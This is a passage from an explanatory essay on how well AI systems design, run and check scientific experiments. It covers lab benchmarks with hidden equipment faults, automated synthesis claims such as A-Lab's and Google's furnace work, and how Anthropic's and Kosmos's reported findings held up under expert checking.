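Wen and Liu wrote a reference program that passes all six campaigns, but they set the pass marks so that it would. They estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours per campaign, but no expert attempted one. They also cite a separate study in which Bayesian optimisation beat expert chemists at choosing reaction conditions. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Scientists' unaided judgement may therefore not be the best standard for models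 in this kind of search.

Most of these benchmarks return results almost at once, but SlowLab imitates the delays of real research. The agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. Each crop occupies a compartment for 180 days, so the agent has time for about two rounds of planting. At the end it recommends one set of growing conditions, and the benchmark scores the recommendation by the profit per square metre those conditions earn in other years' weather.

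Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models on 48 simulated sites. The models' recommendations earned between €28.02 and €29.62 per square metre. A standard grower's setting earned €29.34 without any experiments, and a version of Bayesian optimisation that started from this setting earned €33.62. The comparison was uneven because the models weren't given the standard setting. They improved on their own first guesses by €1.27 to €2.65, while the optimiser improved on the grower's setting by €4.28. If the models had started from the grower's setting and made the same gains, they would still have reached at most about €32.

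Ding and Feng also applied other methods to the evidence each campaign had collected, to produce a new recommendation. None did significantly better, so the models' main problem was probably where they started and what they tried. The models also nearly always planted in two batches and waited for the first harvest before planting again, although they could have staggered the crops and learned from some before planting others. Stronger models might do better, and Ding and Feng did not calibrate their simulated greenhouses to a real one.

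### Better models or better search

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), Gupta, Hartford and Liu replaced real experimental results with shuffled ones and found that open language models chose the next experiment just as well. The models were relying on what they already knew and ignoring the feedback. Standard search methods consistently beat them. In March 2026, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the biotechnology company Owkin reported a different result for an agent working with Cell Painting, a method that stains the parts of cells so that microscopes can record how treatments change them. The agent made 53.4% more discoveries with feedback than from prior knowledge alone.

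Stronger models have also narrowed the gap on the newer benchmarks. On Autonomous Science Bench, the pass rate was 28% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 72% for GPT-6 Astra, which cost 28 times as much. On TwinLab-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.9 at medium reasoning effort and 40.2 at high effort. In Kuroki and colleagues' simulated reactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the mechanism more often than Bayesian optimisation did, but less often than a program that could simulate every candidate mechanism before choosing an experiment.

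Yuh and colleagues combined the two approaches. In their system, Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations that might explain the data. A numerical program then fits the equations, calculates how probable each one is, and picks the experiment expected to be most informative about them. On four simulated benchmarks, this system made smaller prediction errors and found the exact form of the equation more often than Claude Opus 5.5 did when it chose the experiments and predicted the results itself. The researchers hid the variable names in three of the four benchmarks, so the model could not use much of the background knowledge it would normally draw on. Similarly, *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* found that search methods built on large pretrained models beat a language model that predicted outcomes from earlier results in its prompt.

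A search method still needs knowledge to start from. In SlowLab's pilot study, plain Bayesian optimisation without the grower's setting did €7.30 per square metre worse than running no experiments. A search method also needs options that someone can express as numbers or list in a catalogue. A program can search for a substrate concentration that distinguishes two equations, but it would not have found the fault in the oyster assay unless somebody had listed the one-microlitre transfer as an option.

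Language models can sometimes add experiments of their own. In successful runs on TwinLab-Bench, 36% of the experiments agents requested matched none of the expert's steps, and most of these were controls the agents had designed. Three agents independently devised the same small pilot experiment, which varied two preparation steps together to find out whether the problem was a clot in the sample or a missing reagent.

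## Do models notice when the apparatus misleads them?

In the oyster assay, Claude Opus 5.5 never tested the pipetting step that was making its readings too low. King argues that when an experiment fails, an AI scientist has to work out whether the result contradicts the hypothesis or comes from the procedure, a reagent, the instrument or the analysis. Suspecting the right cause takes physical common sense, which is hard to test without real equipment.

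AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), released in November 2026, is a test of this kind. Seven language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, directed 4,079 real experiments in two automated laboratories. In some runs, the pipetting went wrong partway through and the model was not told.

### Liquids, colours and twelve attempts

Tong Xie, founder of the company 律动造物, started the project. According to Sina, the University of New South Wales, the National University of Singapore, EPFL in Lausanne and the University of California, Berkeley led it together. Participants include Gerbrand Ceder, who created A-Lab, and Philippe Schwaller, who also worked on the test of simulated reaction mechanisms.

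The model proposes a recipe, machines mix it, a sensor measures the result, and the model uses the reading to decide what to try next. The organisers chose coloured and acidic solutions because they are cheap and quick to work with but involve real handling errors and noise. Each experiment took about 11 minutes of machine time on average.

In the main task, the model receives a target colour and has to find the amounts of four to eight ingredients that reproduce it, usually within 12 attempts. A related task uses recipes that are sensitive to acidity (pH). An ingredient that changes the acidity can also change the colour of the others, so the model can't work out each ingredient's effect separately.

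In another task, the models had to dispense a set amount of thick resin. Thick liquid flows slowly and clings to the pipette tip, so a machine that moves at its normal speed draws in too little and leaves some in the tip. Across all the models, the share of attempts that met the standard fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker. Pipetting guides advise slowing down, and the models were presumably trained on some of them, but a guide can't give the right speed for every resin and machine.

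### From 90.74 to 16.46

GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 for finding recipes in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. The other models also generally did better in simulation. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, as did 15 in the corresponding task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met it.

The simulations were digital twins, programs that imitate each laboratory. Models could try recipes on the twin before using real attempts, and the organisers corrected the twin with real measurements. King also recommends testing a new protocol on a computer first. But a twin can reproduce only the effects that someone programmed or that earlier data reveal. If a droplet sometimes stays on the pipette tip and the twin leaves this out, a recipe that works in simulation can fail at the bench.

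A language model makes a worse substitute for a laboratory. Wan and Zhu replayed requests that real laboratories had made and asked a language model to supply the readings. Its answers differed from the laboratory's records on 41% of requests when it had only a description of the task. They still differed on 14% when it could consult the laboratory's raw materials, partly because it copied numbers wrongly. These figures don't apply to AISLE's twins, but an agent that practised on such a substitute would learn to expect results the laboratory never produced.

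The fall in GPT-5.5's score doesn't show how much of the difficulty was due to poor judgement. Even if the colour changed linearly with each of eight ingredients, a model with no prior information about them would have to estimate nine numbers from 12 noisy attempts. Zero successes in 54 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. If the two sites made similar numbers of attempts, the difference between Sydney and Singapore suggests that local equipment affected the scores.

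We can't tell whether a model is weak or the task is hard without giving chemists, or a standard search program, the same 12 attempts on the same machines. Sina reports no such comparison. Models can improve real recipes when they have far more attempts. Over six rounds, GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside cells and cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with the previous best.

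The scores reported for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.5, come from simulation. It scored 96.53 for finding recipes, but GPT-5.5 had also scored over 90 on that simulated task, so the score is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would do with real liquids.

It scored only 24.98 on a simulated safety test, in which the model has to reach a target without entering a forbidden region that the organisers described in advance. No model did this in any run. In one run, GLM predicted that a recipe would have a colour difference of about 1.02 and stay outside the region, but the simulation returned about 1.97 and the recipe entered the region. A careful experimenter would then have allowed for an error at least that large. GLM predicted that its next recipe would be safe too, but that recipe also entered the region, and the run ended.

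### A pipette that changes partway through

The organisers introduced a hidden pipetting error into some recipe searches to test whether models could cope with faulty equipment. The error had a real effect in 20 runs, and the model got back to the target range in 12 of them.

In one run, Claude repeated an earlier recipe, got a clearly different reading and concluded that the system had changed. A chemist who suspected the equipment might well have made the same check. But Claude kept combining readings from before and after the change in its calculations, and got back to the target only in the last round.

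An invented example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the target colour needs 10 units of blue dye, and after six rounds the pipette starts delivering only 80% of what the model requests. The model should now request 12.5 units. If it averages the six old readings with two new ones, it will estimate that the pipette delivers 95%, request about 10.5 units and get 8.4. In the twelfth round, with five new readings, it will request 11 units and get 8.8, which is still 12% short. The old readings were accurate when taken, but the pipette has changed since then. Claude's calculations must have been better than these, since it eventually recovered.

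Kimi also saw that its results no longer agreed, but it attributed the difference to instability or noise and never recovered. Noise was a reasonable first guess, because real readings vary. Repeating the recipe several times would have helped distinguish noise from a lasting pipetting fault, because the fault would remain after the noise averaged out.

The size of the change also helps, if the model knows how much readings normally vary. If repeated readings of one recipe have a standard deviation of s, two of them will differ by more than 2.8s only about one time in twenty. But a model can estimate s only by repeating a recipe, and each repeat uses one of its 12 attempts. Laboratories that do routine testing accept the extra work of measuring a standard sample at regular intervals, so they notice when the instrument drifts.

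Recovery is an imperfect measure of whether a model noticed the fault. A model that adds more blue whenever the mixture looks too pale may return to the target without detecting the pipette fault. That would be enough to match a colour, but a scientist who worked this way would misreport how much dye the mixture contains. The recipe would list 12.5 units when the tube held 10, and a laboratory that followed it with a working pipette would get the wrong colour.

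Gemini had the highest score for finding recipes but did not recover in any of its three runs with a fault. This might mean that searching and handling faults are separate skills, but three runs are very few. If each of the seven models had a 60% chance of recovering in each of three runs, the chance that at least one model would fail all three would be more than one in three.

A fuller test would count false alarms. Suppose a pipette malfunctions in one run out of ten, and a model reports a fault in 80% of the runs that have one and 20% of those that don't. Fewer than a third of its reports would be correct, and researchers who stopped to investigate each one would soon start ignoring them. A model that attributed every surprising result to faulty equipment would also miss discoveries.

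### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

Google reported a much better result with real equipment in August 2026. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extended Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating Gemini agents, from proposing hypotheses to helping with experiments. With Gemini 3 Deep Think, they adapted recipes for three semiconductors to one laboratory's furnace, and all three materials grew on the first attempt.

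The materials were single-layer sheets of molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. The method, chemical vapour deposition, passes hot vapours over a surface, where they react and form a crystal. Temperature, gas flow and timing settings that work in one furnace may fail in another if the vapour cools sooner or the thermometer sits further from the sample.

Haozhe Wang, who took part in the work at Duke University, told Sun Tao of China Science Daily that students usually compare conditions from different papers, try them in their own furnace and may spend months making adjustments (*一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, 2026). Wang's group found that good published results often depended on a particular machine, its modifications and its users' habits. The researchers therefore gave the model the limits of their own equipment along with the literature, and it produced recipes within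 minutes.

This supports the view that models can learn a good deal of practical judgement from records. Wenbin Kang, a mechanical engineer at City University of Hong Kong, told Sun that automated laboratories usually find good settings by running many experiments, whereas Gemini inferred them from prior knowledge. Kang thinks Gemini's approach could be orders of magnitude faster if the result holds up.

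The furnace experiment was easier than AISLE's in some ways. Many researchers had already published recipes for these materials, but nobody had published one for AISLE's target colours on its particular machines. The goal was also to grow a single layer, whereas AISLE's models had to meet a strict numerical standard. The crystals from the quick recipes were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised ones, according to TechFeed (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder. Google's account does not describe a hidden fault in the furnace, so the experiment shows that Gemini can adapt a recipe but not whether it would have noticed a faulty thermometer.

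Three successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A method that works 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. These three successes were not fully independent, because the materials are chemically similar and grew in the same laboratory. Schmidgall said it was unknown whether the recipes would work elsewhere. Sun remarks in the article that the hard part is often making something reliably a hundred times rather than once.

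Other scientists have the same concern about recipes written by people. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis* (2026) takes molybdenum disulfide grown in this way as one of its two cases, and it cites a study of how the crucible's shape affects the crystals. A recipe that left out that shape could therefore fail in a second laboratory even if the model had reasoned well.

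Earlier demonstrations have similar limits. ChemAgents, a system of language-model agents, carried out six multistep chemical tasks and a seventh in a new laboratory. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), these runs show that the system can perform prescribed tasks, but not that its abilities transfer between laboratories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a few demonstrations can't reveal how often rare accidents happen. A fault that ruins one run in a hundred would probably not appear in seven runs, but would soon occur in a laboratory that operates every day.

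Google's other furnace experiment took much longer. The team wanted to make an MXene, a layered material that Wang's laboratory had not made before. The usual starting material, titanium tetrachloride, is toxic and reacts violently with air. Co-Scientist suggested hexachloroethane instead, a fairly stable powder, and generated more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments with human feedback, the researchers saw a signal typical of the material.

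Wang told Sun that they didn't celebrate because one peak isn't enough to identify a material. The product has a layered structure similar to the intended one, but they still have to confirm how its atoms are arranged. LK-99 also produced a striking signal, which other chemists later traced to an impurity. People loaded the samples by hand, and Wang calls the process a collaboration between people and AI, not a closed loop.

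### Reading an instrument and trusting it

Researchers also test models' physical understanding without a laboratory. In a test of intuitive physics, they might show a model a video of a ball rolling behind a screen and ask whether what happens next is possible. In an instrument-reading test, they might show it a photograph of a dial and ask for the reading. Both kinds of question have agreed answers, so a program can grade them easily.

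A model that does well on either test may still judge laboratory results poorly. Unlike a ball that vanishes behind a screen, the pipette that delivered too little in the oyster assay broke no rule about how objects behave. The scientist had to know which of the many possible faults were likely, and which of those would make the readings about 30% too low.

A model that reads a dial correctly will still get a wrong value if the instrument is wrong, and it can discover the error only by comparing the reading with something else. Claude and Kimi both noticed that their readings had changed, but they interpreted the change differently, and a photograph of the instrument could not have shown them what it meant.

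AISLE tests instrument reading as part of a longer task, in which the model works out a substance's pKa from spectra. The pKa is the pH at which half the molecules have given up a particular hydrogen ion. If losing the ion changes the colour, the share of molecules that have lost it is

$$f=\frac{1}{1+10^{\,\mathrm{p}K_a-\mathrm{pH}}}$$

Suppose the spectrum shows that 24% have lost the ion at pH 7. The pKa is then about 7.5. Misreading 24% as 30% would change the pKa by only about 0.1, so a small error in reading the spectrum has little effect on the result.

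But some substances can give up more than one hydrogen ion, and each ion has its own pKa. A model that measured only between pH 5 and 9 could read every spectrum correctly and still miss a second pKa at 11. The best model in AISLE passed 12 of its 18 runs on this task, and the worst passed 2. Some runs failed because the pKa values were inaccurate, and others because the model reported the wrong number of them. The agents with table-top physics instruments similarly lost far more points analysing measurements than operating the equipment.

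Predicting what an experiment will look like is harder than recognising an impossible scene, but models have made some progress at it. Schmidgall and colleagues used Gemini to predict the patterns that colonies of engineered bacteria form at different concentrations of a chemical. Its images matched unpublished laboratory results on three of four measures of shape. The model was filling in gaps between conditions it had already seen, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown it could predict the patterns of a new kind of colony.

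A model that can predict a normal result could eventually detect broken equipment by comparing its prediction with the actual result. AISLE makes this kind of comparison unusually easy because the model is given the target colour and can detect a miss. In research on an unknown effect, nobody can supply the correct result in advance, which leads to the experimenter's regress. A surprising pattern in a bacterial colony might come from the engineered gene, a contaminated plate or an incubator that ran two degrees too warm, and the model would have to identify the incubator as a possible cause before it could check it.

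## Have findings made with AI survived checking?

Once a laboratory publishes a finding made with AI, other scientists can look for faults that the system and its developers missed. Where they have looked closely, the measurements have mostly held up. Scientists have argued instead about what the measurements meant and whether the finding was new.

### Forty-one materials in seventeen days

A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in California that chemists criticised in the same year as LK-99, makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. People had picked the targets from databases of compounds that computers predicted to be stable. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray machine recorded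 each product's diffraction pattern. A program inferred from the pattern which substances the product contained. If less than half of the product was the target, another program suggested a new recipe.

A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. For X-rays of wavelength λ and layers a distance d apart, the angle θ satisfies Bragg's law:

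$$\lambda=2d\sin\theta$$

The pattern is a row of peaks, one for each set of layers. To identify a substance, an analyst calculates the pattern a candidate structure would give, then adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. They usually judge the match by eye as well as by its numerical score, but A-Lab had automated the whole procedure.

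Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results within days. He then checked every claimed product with Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and others, who together counted 43. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the calculated patterns matched the measured ones so poorly that a trained chemist would have rejected them. Their most common objection was that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known substances in which different elements share the same positions at random.

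### Two metals in the same place

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide show how this can happen. They have the same crystal structure and almost the same spacing between layers. With ordinary laboratory X-rays, magnesium oxide has one of its strongest peaks at 42.9°, and nickel oxide has the corresponding peak at 43.3°. When heated together, the two oxides mix in any proportion, and the mixture's peak falls between those angles.

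A computer search for new compounds might instead include an ordered crystal, in which nickel occupies every fourth metal position. Its main peaks would be in nearly the same places as the mixture's. Only a few weak extra peaks, from the regular arrangement of the two metals, would distinguish it from the mixture. If those peaks are missing, the powder is probably the familiar mixture.

There is also a reason to expect the mixture. Stability calculations usually describe a crystal at absolute zero, but a furnace is hot, and heat favours disorder. If nickel fills a quarter of the metal positions at random, the disorder lowers the free energy at 1,200 kelvin by

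$$RT\left(\tfrac14\ln 4+\tfrac34\ln\tfrac43\right)\approx 5.6\ \text{kJ per mole of metal atoms}$$

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. An ordered arrangement that saves less energy than this will not survive in the furnace.

A solid-state chemist who sees two similar metals in a formula will therefore suspect a mixture before a new compound. A-Lab's software lacked this judgement. It could find the best match for a pattern, but its procedure had no step for checking whether something more ordinary would match just as well. All of its predicted targets had each element in its own position, so the predictions it tried to confirm did not include mixtures.

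Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied at first that a person could refine the patterns better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in 2026 in *Author Correction*. They reported that they had re-analysed the patterns by hand and that the platform had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases. X-ray diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They had also dropped another compound, which had been in the software's training data by mistake. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

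Only a tenth of the software's successes remain in doubt after the correction, so it looks much better than Leeman and colleagues had made it look. The original team did the re-analysis, but outside reviewers assessed it. The correction does not support the claim that made the work famous, that a robot had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science. Checking the results also took a lot of work. The robots ran for 17 days, but two groups of chemists had to go through the patterns by hand, and the correction appeared more than two years after the paper.

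### A repeat that an agent saw by eye

In September 2026, biologists argued again over the word "novel." Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an unusual run of repeated DNA and later turned it into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said Claude had found something reminiscent of it "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

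The scientists had asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

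The published finding came from a side investigation. An AI agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeat "by eye". It counted the copies, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The repeat array has between 3 and 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long, next to the enzyme's gene and a partner gene. It has none of the cas genes that accompany CRISPR.

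The agent did more than follow a fixed procedure. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, and misses anything odd that falls outside them. They also looked inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, and traced the agent's behaviour to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. Like Jain with LK-99, the agent noticed an oddity that nobody had asked about, but Jain also knew what the oddity meant.

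Anthropic's own scientists did the checking, and people did all the laboratory work. They found that cells make a set of separate short RNAs from the array. In published data on a virus of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array is evidently in use. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that the system's usefulness was unclear because nobody knew what it did.

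Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, read the material and called it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology, according to *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Others were annoyed. A biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes the finding as a pattern around an enzyme that was already known. It also reports the view that science advances through collaboration and a growing stock of tools, which doesn't fit how AI companies present their systems as discoverers.

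A biologist in Copenhagen complained that his doctoral work had described the pattern first, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. His doctoral work was unpublished, so neither an agent nor a person could have found it in a literature search.

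If he is right, Anthropic loses its claim to priority, but the finding becomes more secure because two groups would have reached the same pattern independently. It would also show that specialists could find the pattern without AI, and allow a rough comparison of speed. The agents took under a day and the Copenhagen team worked for four years, though it presumably spent much of that time on what the enzymes do. Answering that question takes more resources than finding the pattern. The agents' search used 215.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but working out the function may take a laboratory years, and people will decide which experiments to do.

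### Proteins that stick to scorpion toxins

Sometimes a laboratory can test an AI system's output directly, with little room for argument about the result. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), for example, describes how the company gave one of its in-house Claude models five toxins and had it design minibinders, small proteins made to bind to one chosen molecule. Scorpions sting at least 1.2 million people a year and kill more than 3,250, and manufacturers still make antivenom by injecting venom into horses and other animals.

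Claude worked from one prompt and four follow-ups that Anthropic had written with Citrini Research, an investment research firm, so people had chosen the toxins. InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок* (2026) reports that Claude produced 318,484 designs in 64 hours using 12 protein-design tools. It chose 180 of them for laboratory testing, and researchers later used the model to add 31 more.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the 211 proteins by different methods and measured whether they bound to the toxins. To count as a binder, a design had to bind consistently in both laboratories, bind tightly enough, and show no noticeable binding to an unrelated human protein, a control against proteins that stick to everything. Seventeen designs (8%) passed, and together they bound four of the five toxins. In one set of designs that each targeted a single toxin, 11 of 60 (18%)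 passed. None of the designs meant to bind several toxins at once passed.

The two laboratories' agreement makes a faulty instrument an unlikely explanation, but the test is weaker evidence of how well Claude chose. Claude sent roughly one design in 1,500 to be tested. To find out how much that selection helped, a laboratory would also have to test some of the designs Claude rejected.

Both companies measured binding with surface plasmon resonance, an optical method that follows molecules as they attach to a surface and come off again. The result is a dissociation constant, K_D, which is smaller for tighter binding. If there is plenty of binder, at concentration B, the share of the toxin that is bound at any moment is

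$$\text{share bound}=\frac{B}{B+K_D}$$

At a concentration of 90 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 10 nanomolar binds 90% of the toxin, which may or may not be enough to protect a person.

A bound toxin can also remain dangerous. Scorpion neurotoxins act by attaching to channels in nerve cells, and a binder on the far side of the toxin may leave the harmful side exposed. The body might also clear a binder this small before it works, or mount an immune response to it. The main limitation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026), is that none of the designs has been shown to neutralise venom. Showing this would take tests on cells, then animals and eventually patients, each slower and more expensive than the last.

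An earlier campaign, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, allows some comparison with people. Adaptyv tested designs against 15 targets and had previously run design competitions on some of the same kinds of problem. Wilke (2026) reports in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* that 354 of the 1,320 designs with reliable measurements bound their targets. Cells produced 95% of the proteins, matching the best rate in a competition with hundreds of expert designers. On one target, Claude's tightest design had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for a competition's winning entry that the laboratory remade and measured on the same plate. However, the people had entered earlier, when the design tools were not as good.

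Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that the tools deserve much of the credit. Claude ran specialist programs that protein designers already use every day, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that covered which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. Much of the domain judgement was therefore in the prompt, and the result doesn't show whether Claude would have had the same judgement without it. The prompt also counts against the view that such know-how passes only from person to person, because somebody had written it down and a model could use it.

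Horsman estimates that the computing took 12,500 hours on H100 chips and that the laboratory tests probably cost $100,000 or more. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the computing cost about $31,000, so checking the designs cost more than producing them.

### Four statements in five

No company sells a test for a written scientific argument, as some do for proteins, so someone has to check it statement by statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, arranged such a check for the AI system of that name, which the company Edison Scientific built to make discoveries from existing data. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective. Its agents then spend up to 12 hours choosing and running analyses and searching the literature, after which the system writes three or four reports.

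The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge each one. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They had to reproduce the statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and they counted it as refuted if they got a different answer. Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The percentages fit these counts:

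| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true share could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Still, the order fits the tests of raw data, in which models handled the early steps better than the final inference. A discovery usually needs all three kinds of statement. If a conclusion depended on one of each and the errors were independent, it would be right only about 41% of the time.

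In one of the reports, Kosmos's interpretation went further than its data. Researchers had found that cooling protects the brains of mice from injury, and they gave Kosmos their measurements of chemicals in the brain before publishing their own conclusions. Like them, it found that the largest changes were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and nine of its top 15 chemicals matched theirs. Kosmos then concluded that the brain was recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. The data showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion can't be considered definitive.

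Academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run had done research that would have taken them about six months. The company calculated about four months, assuming that a scientist takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, and would read all 1,500 papers that Kosmos read. Few scientists would read that many to answer one question.

Under the same assumptions, if each of the 55 data statements needed a fresh two-hour analysis, an expert would need about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to check them all. A scientist can rely on a Kosmos report without checking every statement, but has to know which ones to doubt, and that takes the judgement the system was supposed to spare them.

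### Hypotheses for other people to test

Before the furnace work, Google's Co-Scientist stopped one step earlier than Kosmos. It did not carry out or analyse experiments, as Mitchener and colleagues note. Its developers described the first laboratory tests of its suggestions in a 2025 preprint and in Nature in 2026. People chose the research problems and decided which suggestions to test.

In one laboratory test, existing drugs that Co-Scientist had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells at concentrations that doctors could plausibly reach in a patient. Many compounds that slow cancer cells in a dish later fail in people, so a clinical trial would still have to show that the drugs help patients.

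Another test concerned treatments for liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, tried drugs against three targets suggested by Co-Scientist and two he had picked himself, using organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the system's three targets reduced the scarring, and those against Peltz's two did not. Scientists rarely compete with an AI system in the same experiment. But if drugs against two of the five targets were going to work anyway, chance alone would put both targets among the system's three 30% of the time. An outside specialist told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

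In the most publicised case, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the DNA packs itself into a shell and attaches to tails from different viruses to get into new hosts. Given the problem, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. The experiments that confirmed it had already been done, so checking Co-Scientist's answer required no new ones.

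New Scientist later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper in which the same group described the stealing of tails. Penadés accepted that the pieces of the answer had already been published, though nobody had put them together. Co-Scientist had therefore connected published facts, as Jain did. It had more help than Jain, however, because it was given one of the main clues and a problem that specialists knew to be important and solvable.

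### The right algebra for the wrong question

In theoretical physics, the checker has no measurement to compare the result with. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper in Physics Letters B in 2025 and said its main idea had come from GPT-5. In it, he examines whether quantum mechanics can be modified in a certain way without violating relativity.

Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that the rule for how a state changes does not depend on the state itself. Physicists have explored nonlinear versions, and have known since about 1990 that many of these would let people send signals faster than light. Relativity also requires a theory to give the same final state regardless of the order in which it handles events too far apart for light to connect, because observers who move differently disagree about that order.

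A method from the 1940s, named after Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, makes this precise. It moves the state Ψ forward in time separately at each point x, using an operator H(x). For two points x and y that light cannot connect, the order makes no difference if

$$[H(x),H(y)]\,\Psi=\big(H(x)H(y)-H(y)H(x)\big)\Psi=0$$

In a nonlinear theory H depends on the state, so moving forward at y also changes the H that applies at x. Writing δ_yH(x) for that change, and choosing units in which Planck's constant drops out, the condition becomes

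$$\Big([H(x),H(y)]+i\big(\delta_yH(x)-\delta_xH(y)\big)\Big)\Psi=0$$

In a journal paper, Hsu derived conditions with extra terms of this kind and concluded that nonlinear modifications violate them. Hsu used separate copies of AI models to propose steps and to check them. The referees accepted the result, and a physicist can repeat the algebra in an afternoon.

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London, who works on alternatives to standard quantum theory, objected that the condition used in the paper doesn't test what it was meant to test. He did not think the problem was an error in the algebra. He used the paper as an example of "science slop", plausible work that AI has made easy to produce. Hsu defended the paper, though he had warned that models make conceptual mistakes as well as calculation errors, and had compared working with them to having a brilliant but unreliable colleague.

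The models that checked the steps had been asked whether each line followed from the one before, so they could have caught a wrong sign. Oppenheim questioned whether it was the right calculation to do. His check needed no equipment and probably only a few hours, but very few people could have done it, and it did not settle the dispute.

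## Can a cheap check be built for the natural sciences?

Chemists took far longer to check A-Lab's 41 materials than the robots took to make them. A scientific equivalent of Lean's kernel would let researchers check findings as fast as models produce them, and let developers train models by rewarding correct findings. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single framework can verify every scientific claim. Researchers instead use partial substitutes: automated laboratories, simulated worlds, answer keys written by experts, and forecasts scored against later results.

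### More ideas than tests

Economists at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech have tried to measure how much faster scientists are generating ideas than testing them. Their paper, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), draws on 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

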